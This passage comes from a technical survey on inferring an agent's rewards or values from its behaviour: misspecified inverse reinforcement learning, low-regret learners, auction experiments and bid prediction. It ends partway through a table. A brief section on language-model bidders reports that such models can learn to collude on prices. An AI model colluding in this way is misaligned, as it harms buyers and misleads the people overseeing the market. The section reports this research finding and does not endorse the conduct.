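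Skalse and Abate's later results are more pessimistic. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. It shows that whenever behaviour varies continuously with the rewards, reward functions at a distance of 1 can produce almost identical policies. With β = 1 and two actions, for example, rewards of 0.01 and 0 lead the agent to choose the first action 50.25 per cent of the time, and reversing the rewards lowers this to 49.75 per cent. A beginner who is still trying everything about equally often could therefore have either preference. Considering only large rewards does not solve the problem, because shaping can make rewards large while leaving the differences between actions tiny.

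A slightly wrong discount factor can also change the answer. Suppose a film is better than starting a series by 1, and the subscriber's discount factor is 0.49, but the observer assumes 0.50. Adding 100 to the reward for the first episode and subtracting 200 from every option after it makes no difference to behaviour at 0.50, so the observer cannot rule this change out. At 0.49 it raises the value of starting the series by

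100 − 0.49 × 200 = 2

and the series now appears better than the film. Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this kind can occur however close the two discount factors are, and that small errors about the transition probabilities have similar effects.

These are worst cases, and this one requires rewards about 100 times larger than the difference between the film and the series. If the observer could limit the change after the first episode to 10 instead of 200, the value of starting the series would rise by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still among those allowed.

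Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they also give conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so better models of people would lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, strong log-concavity, is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

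An observer can also try to predict an agent's actions without identifying a single goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, considering every model of the world and its rewards that is compatible with the system's past behaviour. A narrow enough range of actions could be useful even if the goal remained unknown. But the observer must still assume something about how the system's model guides its actions, because every action would remain possible if the planner were unrestricted.

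## How much of a goal low regret can reveal

Assuming that a learner does fairly well by its own standards rules out most reversed goals but leaves many others possible. In search auctions, this assumption narrowed an advertiser's value to a range of prices. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the observer knows nothing about the rewards beforehand, low regret reveals only which action the learner likes best.

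### The model and its results

In their model, the true rewards R* never change, and there is no discounting. Before each round, the observer uses the learner's earlier actions to propose a reward function R_t. The observer succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average error then shrinks to zero.

The learner is one of two kinds. A no-regret learner has a total regret of at most f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann rule with its current estimate R̂_t in place of the true rewards, and its estimates improve over time:

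Σ over t of [ max over a of |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ] ≤ f(T)

When there is only one state, the three measures of error are

- best action: Σ over t of [ max over a of R*(a) − R*(the action R_t ranks first) ]
- choice probabilities: Σ over t of KL(π_t || π*), where π_t and π* are the Boltzmann policies for R_t and R*
- rewards: Σ over t of [ max over a of |R_t(a) − R*(a)| ]

| Learner | Best action | Choice probabilities | Rewards |
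|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Error at most 1 + f(T) | Error can grow as fast as T | Error can grow as fast as T |
| Boltzmann | Conjecture | Conjecture | Error grows more slowly than T |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the same pattern for tasks with several states.

### Copying the last action

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the observer only has to copy. In each round, the observer proposes a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did last and 0 for everything else. The proof that this works assumes rewards between 0 and 1:

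1. In the first round the observer has to guess, which costs at most 1.
2. In every later round, the observer's favourite is the learner's previous action. It falls short of the best action by exactly as much as the learner did one round earlier.
3. The observer therefore repeats the learner's losses from rounds 1 to T − 1. These add up to at most f(T), so the total is at most 1 + f(T).

The subscriber's rewards are 1 for thrillers, 0.8 for comedies and 0 for horror films. They try a horror film, then a comedy, and watch thrillers from then on, so they lose 1, then 0.2, then nothing. An observer who starts by guessing comedies loses 0.2, 1, 0.2 and then nothing, for a total of 1.4 compared with the subscriber's 1.2.

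An observer who must make a single recommendation at the end can choose the action the learner took most often. With k actions, the learner must have taken it at least T/k times. If it is worse than the best action by Δ, those rounds alone add at least ΔT/k to the learner's regret, which cannot exceed f(T). So Δ is at most k·f(T)/T. With three genres, 10,000 evenings and a total regret of 100, the recommendation is within 0.03 of the best.

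The proposed rewards of 1 and 0 are good enough for recommending thrillers, but they do not show how the subscriber feels about comedies.

### Copying when actions lead to new states

For tasks with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the observer predict, in each state, the action that the learner last took there. They state that the resulting error is at most |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, but they give no separate proof. The proof for one state does not carry over, because they measure the error by replaying the episode from the beginning using the observer's predicted actions, and a different action can lead to different states.

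Suppose a room has two doors. The room on the left gives a reward of 1 in every round, the room on the right gives nothing, and neither has an exit. A learner who goes left immediately has no regret. The observer must predict a door before seeing anything. If the prediction is wrong, the replay stays in the right-hand room for good, and the observer loses 9,999 over 10,000 rounds, although the stated limit is 3. Only a lucky or well-informed learner could have avoided regret, but the theorem's assumptions allow for such learners.

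The strategy does work if outcomes are deterministic and the observer's first prediction leaves the replay in the starting state. The replay then follows the learner's path exactly one step behind, and the cost is at most 1 + f(T). If outcomes are random, the replay may reach states where the learner has never been, so the observer has no action to copy.

The stated limit would hold if we counted the observer's errors only in the states that the learner visits. The observer could then make one blind guess per state and otherwise repeat the learner's earlier choices. Its total loss would be at most |S| + f(T), as long as the loss from each choice is at most 1 and stays the same over time.

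### Why the other rewards stay hidden

The impossibility proof needs only a subscriber who watches a thriller every evening. With two genres, consider two possible reward functions:

| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent subscriber | ½ | ½ |
| Thriller fan | 1 | 0 |

Watching only thrillers causes no regret under either reward function. The record is the same in both cases, so the observer proposes the same rewards. But the thriller's true reward differs by ½ between the two cases, so the two errors add up to at least ½ in every round. Over T rounds, the total error is therefore at least T/4 in one of the cases. Requiring the rewards to sum to a fixed value doesn't help, because both reward functions already sum to 1.

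The error in the choice probabilities also grows in proportion to T. With β = 5, the Boltzmann rule gives thrillers a probability of 50 per cent for the indifferent subscriber and 99 per cent for the fan, and no single prediction is close to both. This error concerns what a person with the same rewards would do if they followed the Boltzmann rule. The observer can still safely forecast that the actual subscriber will choose another thriller.

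This subscriber never learns anything, but *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that does. It tries the options at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then commits to the one with the best average. Over a million rounds, it explores for about 10,000, so its regret per round is small. But the length of the exploration and the choices made during it don't depend on the rewards, so an observer can see which option won but not by how much. An observer can infer the size of a reward from exploration only if the learner explores differently when the reward is different.

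### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner does behave differently when the rewards are different, and it never completely gives up an action. For this learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simple estimator:

1. Calculate p_t(a), the share of earlier rounds in which the learner took action a.
2. Find the rewards for which the Boltzmann rule would give exactly those shares:

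R_t(a) = (1/β) · [ ln p_t(a) − average over b of ln p_t(b) ] + σ/k

Here k is the number of actions, and σ is the sum the observer has chosen for the rewards. The observer must know β.

Suppose the subscriber with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and β = 5 watches 145 thrillers, 54 comedies and 1 horror film in 200 evenings. With σ = 1.8, the estimates are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.00. If one of the thrillers had been a second horror film, the estimates would have been 0.95, 0.75 and 0.10. With no horror films at all, the formula would require the logarithm of zero, so the guarantee covers only rounds after the learner has tried every action.

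The estimator treats the record as if it came from an expert with a fixed policy. Its guarantee comes from the assumption that the learner's mistakes about the rewards fade. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every such round t is at most

(2/(βκ_t)) · √(2 ln(2k(T − 1)/δ)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(κ_t (t − 1))

where κ_t is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the true Boltzmann policy.

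The first term is sampling error, which would exist even if the learner had known the true rewards from the start. The second comes from the learner's mistaken estimates. If f(T) grows as √T and κ_t does not approach zero, both terms shrink roughly as 1/√t. If learning takes up a fixed share of the record, as in the earlier example of pooled data, f(T) grows in proportion to T and the second term never disappears.

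When there are several states, the observer applies the estimator to each state separately and gives less weight to errors in states the learner has rarely visited. This estimates the action values rather than the immediate rewards, so the ambiguity from shaping remains.

### Decisive learners reveal less

As β grows, the learner chooses its worst action exponentially less often, so 1/κ_t grows much faster than the factor 1/β in the sampling term shrinks. The guarantee therefore soon becomes useless. For the subscriber with β = 5, 10,000 evenings and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is 4.3, although the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

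The guarantee is far too pessimistic in this case, because the typical sampling error for horror films is only about 0.02. But the difficulty is real for more decisive learners. The table shows roughly how many evenings the observer needs to estimate the gap between thrillers and horror films with a standard error of 0.05, if the subscriber already knows their own tastes.

| β | Share of horror films | Evenings needed |
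|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 10,600 |
| 1 | 17% | 3,300 |
| 3 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3,300 |
| 10 | 0.004% | 100,000 |

A very indecisive subscriber's preferences are also hard to infer, because they barely affect what the subscriber watches. Preferences are easiest to infer when a subscriber makes mistakes regularly, but makes large ones much less often than small ones.

Petriconi and colleagues encounter the same problem with learners that use Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. They convert these probabilities into the gaps that the learner believes exist between the options. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, a tiny error in it becomes a large error in the gap, so they use only rounds in which the learner tried something other than its most frequent choice and both options had a reasonable probability. In their simulations,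 the share of such rounds fell towards zero as the learner settled on one option. A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never settles completely, so an observer can always collect more evidence by watching longer.

### What the conjectures would add

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can keep the total error in a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities to the order of β√(kT). For problems with several states, they conjecture a limit that grows as β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. These conjectures matter because their limits do not involve κ_t and so do not grow exponentially with β. The averaging estimator already makes this total error grow more slowly than T. If no estimated reward is off by more than e, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most β²e²/2, and the loss from misidentifying the best action is at most 2e.

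As stated, though, the limit of β√(kT) does not depend on how fast the learner learns, and it cannot hold for very slow learners. Suppose the learner believes throughout the T rounds that two genres are equally good, when one reward is T^(−0.1) higher than it believes and the other is T^(−0.1) lower. The learner's errors add up to T^0.9, which the model allows. The learner chooses between the genres at random, so the observer cannot tell which is better. The divergence in each round is proportional to the square of the learner's error, so the total is of order T^0.8, which grows faster than √T.

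Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that a limit of f(T) on the error in choice probabilities implies a limit of the same order on the best-action error, but their proof supports only a limit of order √(T·f(T)). Suppose two actions differ in reward by 0.1, β = 1, and the observer proposes rewards that are almost equal but rank the wrong action first. Over 10,000 rounds the observer loses 1,000 in reward, while the total divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities is only 12.5. This happens because a small gap between actions affects the loss in proportion to its size, but the divergence in proportion to its square. Proving the conjecture for choice probabilities would therefore limit the best-action error to the order of T^(3/4), not √T.

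### The reward function that fits everything

The low-regret condition for fixed, unknown rewards is

R(a′) − (1/T) Σ over t of R(a_t) ≤ ε for every action a′

As with the expert methods, zero rewards satisfy this condition whatever the learner did. When ε is positive, any reward function also satisfies it if scaled down far enough. Requiring the rewards to sum to 1 rules out zero rewards but still allows all the rewards to be equal.

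Assuming more rational behaviour does not solve the problem, because many payoff functions fit even when players are in a Nash equilibrium and the observer knows their strategies exactly. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) therefore aims to estimate the whole set of payoff functions that fit.

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) avoids choosing a reward function. It predicts how players will behave by requiring the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. Among the predictions that meet this requirement, it chooses the most random. The true rewards are among those considered, so the prediction has no more regret than the players did under their own rewards. Including a reward function that is zero everywhere does no harm, because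 every prediction has zero regret under it. The restriction to known features is essential, because with a single agent and unrestricted rewards, only an exact copy of the observed behaviour would meet the requirement.

In an auction, a value of zero does not make the bidder's whole payoff zero, because the bidder still pays. The advertiser in the earlier example can buy q clicks per search for q² dollars and settles at 0.4 clicks, so it pays 16 cents per search. If clicks were worth nothing to it, it would be wasting that 16 cents. An observer who believes that the advertiser's regret is below 16 cents per search can therefore rule out a value of zero. At zero regret, the only value that satisfies the auction inequality is 80 cents per click.

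### What makes auctions easier

The result for the advertiser depends on four advantages that an observer of a film subscriber lacks. In the auction, the unknown is a single number, the observer knows the rules, payments in money fix the scale, and rivals' bids vary.

Suppose first that the advertiser's clicks need not all be worth the same. The unknown is then the total worth B(q) of each quantity q. Zero regret requires

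B(0.4) − 0.16 ≥ B(q) − q² for every q

Getting zero clicks is worth nothing, so the 0.4 clicks must be worth at least 16 cents in total, but they could be worth $10. The observer can still tell what clicks are worth near the point where the advertiser stopped. The last 0.1 clicks were worth at least 7 cents, or 70 cents per click, and the next 0.1 would have been worth at most 9 cents, or 90 cents per click. As the steps get smaller, both limits approach 80 cents per click. An observer could use this to predict how the advertiser would respond to a small change in price, but not how it would respond to losing all the clicks.

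Inferring more unknown parameters requires more varied behaviour. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that when players choose noisily, their observed strategies must provide enough independent equations to determine all the parameters. If the players explore too little, infinitely many parameter values fit, and the set of these values is unbounded unless the observer imposes limits.

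Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, study an agent with k options, each with its own unknown value. The costs of the options change from round to round, and both the agent and the observer see them in advance. The observer predicts the agent's choice as follows:

1. Keep every list of k values that fits the agent's past choices and the limit on its regret.
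2. When the new costs appear, calculate for each option the share of these lists under which it is the best choice.
3. Predict the option with the largest share.

A wrong prediction gives evidence that narrows the set of lists. If the agent's total regret is at most f(T), the regret from following the predictions is at most of order k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T. Even when the agent has no regret, no method can guarantee that following its predictions leads to a total regret below k/4, because the agent may face options that the observer has never seen it choose between.

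This is more than copying can achieve, because the best option changes with the costs. But Alaei and colleagues also assume more, comparing the agent with the best option in every round rather than the best single fixed option. The observer may never learn the value of an option that has always been too expensive to choose.

If all the advertiser's clicks are again worth the same but the observer does not know the auction's rules, the observer can see that 0.4 clicks cost 16 cents but not what any other bid would have brought. The only alternative with a known result is not advertising, which costs nothing and brings no clicks. The observer can therefore infer that a click is worth at least 40 cents, the average price paid, but cannot set an upper limit. The observer can learn the results of other bids only if the advertiser has tried them.

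The role of money becomes clear if an employee sets the bids and cares about the firm's money to an unknown degree λ. The employee's payoff is then vP − λC instead of vP − C. The regret from settling at 0.4 clicks is

λ(v/λ − 0.8)²/4

The ratio v/λ is the highest price the employee would pay for a click. If the observer allows a regret of 0.01, this price lies between 60 cents and $1 when λ is 1, between 17 cents and $1.43 when λ is 0.1, and between zero and $2.80 when λ is 0.01. Setting both v and λ to zero always fits, so the problem of zero rewards returns.

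Other ways of varying the incentives do not reveal the scale of a player's utilities. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026), a moderator privately recommends an action to each player, which also changes what that player expects the others to do. If players sometimes switch to any action at least as good as the recommended one, the moderator can learn each player's utilities up to a positive factor and some additive terms. If they always take the best action, even more utility functions remain possible. Yorulmaz and Başar note that an observer who pays the players can also determine the factor, leaving only the additive terms unknown.

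Finally, suppose that rivals always bid the same. A bidder can then obtain only as many different results as there are positions on the page. In the earlier example with two positions, the top one brought 10 clicks at 75 cents each and the second brought 5 clicks at 20 cents each. An advertiser who bids 60 cents comes second. If it has no regret, its value per click is between 20 cents and $1.30. With a higher value, it would have done better in the top position, and with a lower one, it would have done better not to advertise. More observations of the same auction would not narrow this range.

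If the rival bids less in some weeks and the top position costs only 45 cents per click, the same 60-cent bid wins it. Taking the top position at that price is right only if a click is worth at least 70 cents. The range is now 70 cents to $1.30, although the advertiser's bid has not changed. Over many weeks with widely varying rival bids, the range would narrow towards $1. In the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the subscriber's rewards never change, so the observer cannot find a similar switching point by waiting.

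## Whether real learners fit the low-regret assumption

Inferences that assume low regret are only as reliable as that assumption. Field data such as the Bing records cannot test it, because the observer never learns the true values. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested it with an experiment in which they assigned the values themselves.

### An auction with known values

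The experiment simulated advertising auctions in 24 sessions. In each session, five people bid against each other for 25 minutes, with one auction every second, making 1,500 auctions per session. The researchers randomly assigned the players values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. The page had five positions, with click probabilities from 2 to 38 per cent. Players could change their bids at any time, and their pay depended on their final balance.

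Half the sessions used the generalised second-price rule, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each bidder for what their presence costs the others. Under VCG, a player's best bid is their true value, whatever their rivals do. The researchers told players their values in half the sessions of each kind. In the rest, players had to work them out from their earnings.

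Players changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule when they knew their value and only had to bid it. But they did learn. Nisan and Noti compared what players earned each minute with what the best fixed bid would have earned in that minute. The shortfall decreased under both auction rules, to around 15 per cent by the end.

However, the players differed greatly. In the second half of the session, those with a value of 45 lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with a value of 21 lost more than 50 per cent. The low-value players bid too much. Sensible bids would have left them in the worst positions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. The researchers assigned the values at random, so the difference must come from having a lower value than one's rivals, not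 from differences between the people themselves.

The percentages exaggerate the difference, because low-value players had little to gain. If everyone bids truthfully under the VCG rule, a player with a value of 21 earns 0.42 coins per auction, and one with a value of 45 earns 6.30. The low-value players also had more regret in coins, but a no-regret algorithm might have done no better. With 60 possible bids and 1,500 auctions, the best guarantee exponential weights can give a player with a value of 21 is a regret below 0.83 coins per auction, which is about twice what that player would earn if everyone bid truthfully.

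Nekipelov and colleagues took high regret in the Bing data as a sign that the bidding software was still learning. But in the experiment, regret stayed high for experienced players whose only disadvantage was a low value. The high regret in the Bing data may therefore reflect frustration among the people who set the software's targets.

### How accurate the estimates were

Nisan and Noti calculated how much regret each player would have had in the second half of the session for every whole-number value from 1 to 60, and took the value with the least regret as their estimate. They compared this with methods that assume equilibrium. For the VCG auctions, the equilibrium estimate is the player's average bid. For the second-price auctions, they used Athey and Nekipelov's method, which treats the average bid as a best response to the rivals' bids, and one by the economist Hal Varian, which assumes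 an equilibrium in which everyone pays the VCG prices.

| Auction rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Minimum regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| Second-price | Minimum regret | 25.51% |
| Second-price | Athey and Nekipelov | 28.94% |
| Second-price | Varian | 30.60% |

The error is the root mean square of the individual errors, each as a percentage of the true value. Minimum regret was significantly better than Varian's method at the 5 per cent level, but its other differences from the equilibrium methods were not significant. Even the significant result depends on an adjustment to the bids. Only 13 per cent of the second-price auctions had bids that fitted Varian's equilibrium for any values, so Nisan and Noti adjusted the bids until they fitted. Without the adjustment, the error of Varian's method was 26.80 per cent.

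The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but none of the methods was accurate. An observer who ignored the bids and guessed 30.5 coins for everyone, the middle of the range from 1 to 60, would have had an error of 27.5 per cent. Unlike a constant guess, the estimates did at least tend to rise with the true values.

Overbidding caused errors in all the methods' estimates. In the second-price auctions, the minimum-regret estimate for players with the lowest value was 37 per cent too high on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21. In the VCG auctions, the error was about 40 per cent for players with the lowest value and 13 per cent for those with the highest.

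### Quantal regret

If people reduce their regret only roughly, the value with the least regret is not necessarily the best guess. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, take an average of all the candidate values instead, giving more weight to those that imply less regret:

estimate = Σ v · exp(−λ · regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ · regret(v))

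Both sums run over the candidate values v. If λ is zero, regret has no influence and the estimate is the middle of the range. As λ grows, the estimate approaches the minimum-regret one. Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ so that a value's weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) when its regret rises by about 3 per cent of a typical payoff.

Their example is a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The observer knows all but one of the first player's payoffs:

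| First player's choice | Other plays Left | Other plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | x | 0 |
| Down | 9 | 10 |

In one experimental session, people played Up and Left in 7 per cent of rounds, Up and Right in 4 per cent, Down and Left in 61 per cent, and Down and Right in 28 per cent. The other player therefore chose Left 68 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes equilibrium infers that Up and Down were equally good for the first player:

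0.68x = 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32, so x = 13.7

To calculate regret, the observer compares the first player's average payoff, 0.07x + 8.29, with that of the better fixed action:

regret(x) = max(9.32, 0.68x) − (0.07x + 8.29)

As x increases, regret falls by 0.07 per unit until x reaches 13.7 and then rises by 0.61 per unit. Regret is lowest when Up and Down are equally good, which is also the equilibrium condition. The exact minimum-regret and equilibrium estimates are therefore the same, as they are in all the games of this size that Nisan and Noti studied. They considered only whole numbers, so their minimum-regret estimate is 13.

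The quantal-regret estimate also depends on how steeply regret rises on either side of its minimum at x = 13.7. Regret rises slowly just below 13.7 and much faster just above it, so lower values get more of the weight. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2, and the true payoff was 10.

This session came from an experiment by Selten and Chmura (2008), in which each group of eight people played one of 12 such games for 200 rounds. Nisan and Noti used data from 108 groups. They hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the other seven. They also applied quantal regret to all 1,500 auctions in each session of their own experiment. The table gives root mean square errors, in payoff units for the games and coins for the auctions.

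| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Second-price auctions | 9.73 (Varian), 9.87 (Athey and Nekipelov) | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Quantal regret was significantly better than every other method in all three rows. In the second-price auctions, minimum regret was also significantly better than both equilibrium methods. The earlier comparison of percentage errors in the second half had not shown this.

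### How much the assumed range contributes

An average over a range of values tends towards the middle of that range. The true values are often near the middle too, so part of the gain could come from a well-chosen range rather than from the players' behaviour.

Even in the example, the estimate depends partly on the range of values allowed for x. If x were below 9, Up would be worse than Down whatever the other player did. Values below 9 still carry 27 per cent of the weight because the range starts at zero. Excluding them would raise the estimate from 10.2 to 11.9.

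Quantal regret also loses its advantage over minimum regret when the evidence improves. In six of the 12 games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. When Nisan and Noti used this to combine evidence from both players, minimum regret's error fell from 2.90 to 1.66, while quantal regret's fell only from 2.33 to 1.94. This is what one would expect if averaging mainly protects the estimate from noise.

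In the auctions, pulling estimates towards the middle could in principle explain much of quantal regret's improvement over minimum regret. Guessing 30.5 for everyone gives a root mean square error of 8.85 coins, which is better than either equilibrium method in the second-price auctions. If this guess and the minimum-regret estimates had unrelated errors, averaging them with the best weights would reduce the error from 8.02 to about 5.9, roughly 70 per cent of the improvement that quantal regret achieved.

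But the errors for each value in the second-price auctions do not fit this explanation:

| True value | Guessing 30.5 | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9.5 | 10.06 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 3.5 | 10.30 | 6.66 |
| 33 | 2.5 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| 39 | 8.5 | 5.49 | 4.16 |
| 45 | 14.5 | 6.62 | 2.72 |

Quantal regret was least accurate for values of 27 and 33 and most accurate for 45, whereas a simple pull towards the middle would help most with 27 and 33 and least with 45. The shape of the regret curves probably explains this. Low-value players usually end up in poor positions, which would have suited someone with an even lower value, so their regret rises slowly on the low side and the average moves down. For high-value players, the curve is flatter on the high side, so the average moves up. These shifts correct the errors of minimum regret, which tends to overestimate low values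 and, in the VCG auctions, to underestimate the highest.

How far the average moves still depends on where the range ends. In the two-action games, Nisan and Noti found that quantal regret still did well with much wider ranges, though it needed a higher λ. They report no such test for the auctions, but quantal regret stayed ahead there when they varied λ widely, used only the second half of each session, or measured errors as percentages of the true value.

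### Models of how people depart from equilibrium

People depart from equilibrium in partly predictable ways, so Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret with four models of these departures, using the same 108 groups.

| Model | What it assumes about players | Error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | Low-regret play is more likely | 2.32 | 81% |
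| Action sampling | They respond optimally to 12 remembered moves by opponents | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | They remember six payoffs from each action and pick the action with the higher total | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | They move towards the action that would have paid more, counting losses twice | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response | They follow the Boltzmann rule and allow for others' mistakes | 2.82 | 83% |
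| Nash equilibrium | They respond optimally to each other | 3.41 | 69% |

All four behavioural models had significantly lower errors than Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret had the lowest error, but among the other behavioural models it was significantly better only than impulse balance. A simple assumption about memory was thus about as useful as one about regret.

The comparison favoured the behavioural models in one respect, because Noti gave them the memory sizes and Boltzmann constant that best fitted these same experiments. For quantal regret she used the 3 per cent rule. Choosing λ for each game using the other 11 games did not change the result.

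The behavioural models' estimates were often almost exactly right but occasionally far off. Quantal regret averages over many values, so, as expected, its estimates were seldom almost exact or far off. It is the better choice for an observer who wants to avoid large errors, but an observer who can check doubtful estimates by other means may do better with a model of memory.

### Predicting the next bid

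Advertising platforms often care less about an advertiser's value than about how the advertiser will respond to a change in the auction. Small experiments do not reveal that response because, as Alaei and colleagues point out, a platform typically tests a change on 1 per cent of auctions or fewer, and the effect on each advertiser is too small to notice.

They did not test their own prediction method on data, and its guarantee is loose. Even if an advertiser has no regret and the best of ten options always beats the others by 0.1, the upper bound on wrong predictions in 10,000 auctions is on the order of 920,000.

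Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested predictions on two weeks of data from several thousand Bing advertisers. To predict a bid, the observer needs a learning rule as well as a value. Their main candidate rule was gradient learning, with the bid as the only parameter. They estimated each advertiser's value by quantal regret, then chose the learning rate that best fitted the advertiser's past bid changes. In the first test, they used the first 90 per cent of each advertiser's active hours to predict the rest. In the second, they used the night-time bids of 260 advertisers to predict their daytime bids on days when the daytime bids were clearly higher. The table shows average errors as a percentage of the actual bid.

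| Prediction method | Similar bids | Higher daytime bids |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Best response with a penalty for large changes | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Random forest, from past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Neural network, from past bids | 11.7% | 22.6% |

Standard machine learning was slightly better than gradient learning when the bids stayed similar. When they shifted, gradient learning was significantly better than both machine-learning methods in the table, because the observer could infer from the clicks and costs which way the bids would move. Adding the same economic data to the neural network brought its performance close to that of gradient learning.

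Noti and Syrgkanis conclude that no-regret learning describes advertisers better than immediate best responses do. But most of the gain in accuracy in the first test comes from assuming that bids change gradually. Adding a penalty for large changes cut the error of the best-response method from 27.4 to 11.8 per cent, whereas responding to the whole history instead of the last hour cut it only to 23.8 per cent. The results are stronger evidence that advertisers adjust their bids towards higher profit in small steps than that their regret vanishes. The second test used a daily pattern, not a new auction rule, so it provides less evidence of how advertisers would react to unfamiliar conditions.

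Predictions improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers also care how visible their advertisements are. The error in the first test fell from 12.0 to 10.8 per cent, and predictions improved for 68 per cent of advertisers. If advertisers do pay for visibility, an observer who assumes that they want only clicks will count the value of visibility as part of the value of clicks. The observer can make this mistake even when the agent has low regret, because measuring regret requires first deciding what the agent might want.

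### Bidding software and language models

The regret of the bidding software that Yang and colleagues simulated did not shrink, so low regret may be no safer an assumption for software than for people. Some bidders and sellers are now language models, and tests of whether they learn have given mixed results. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no sign of learning in GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, over 15 rounds. In first-price auctions, the average scaled gap between its bids and the optimal ones was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. Fifteen rounds is a short test, although the human bidders in Nisan and Noti's experiment improved fastest at the start.

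*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more favourable result for models that reason before they act. It shows that an agent eventually responds almost optimally to the other players if it updates its beliefs about them and acts on a belief sampled in proportion to its probability. The result concerns the long run, so an observer with only a short record of behaviour cannot rely on it.

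*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had language models compete as sellers against standard learning algorithms and changed the buyers' preferences partway through. Some models priced at cost, gave up, or adjusted too little after the change. These failures would mislead an observer who assumed low regret. A seller that charges exactly its cost makes no profit, so the observer would infer a lower cost and a normal markup. If a seller keeps its old prices after the buyers' preferences change, the observer may conclude that its costs have changed too.

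Language models can also learn to collude, as Hartline notes when discussing pricing algorithms that Fish and colleagues (2024) built from them. If they do, the observer would overestimate costs instead.

A model's regret may also depend on how its instructions describe earlier rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) investigates this in repeated games where agents choose routes, varying whether the history lists payoffs or regrets and whether it includes the other agents' choices. A bidder's software usually controls what the model sees, so even an observer who knows which model is bidding may not know whether to expect low regret.

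## Whether a learner's behaviour reveals more than an expert's

An expert who always takes the best action shows very little about what the alternatives are worth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit. The driver sometimes gets into dangerous situations, and an observer can see which ones they learn to avoid. A driver who has mastered the circuit rarely gets into them.

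An observer who mistakes a learner driver for an expert may conclude that the driver enjoys danger. Researchers have mostly compared evidence from learners and experts in simulations, where they know both the rewards and the learning rule.

### Learners and noisy experts in small worlds

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, made the comparison directly. Their expert follows the Boltzmann rule with the true action values and never changes. Their learners follow the same rule with estimates that start at zero. After each episode, a learner averages its latest experience into its estimates in one of three ways:

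- Direct evaluation uses all the discounted reward that followed the action.
- Q-learning uses the immediate reward plus the learner's current estimate for the next state.
- TD(λ) mixes the two, from pure Q-learning at λ = 0 to pure direct evaluation at λ = 1.

The observer sees states and actions but not rewards. For each candidate reward function, it calculates the rewards the learner would have received so far, what the learner would then believe, and how likely a learner with those beliefs would be to take the next episode's actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate.

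In the simplest example, action A usually yields an apple and action B a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. The observer watches two rounds to infer which fruit the agent prefers. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β = 1, and the learner treats its first result as reliable. The table shows how much the observer learns in bits, where one bit would be enough to identify the preferred fruit with certainty.

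| Chance of a switch | Bits from the expert | Bits from the learner |
|---|---|---|
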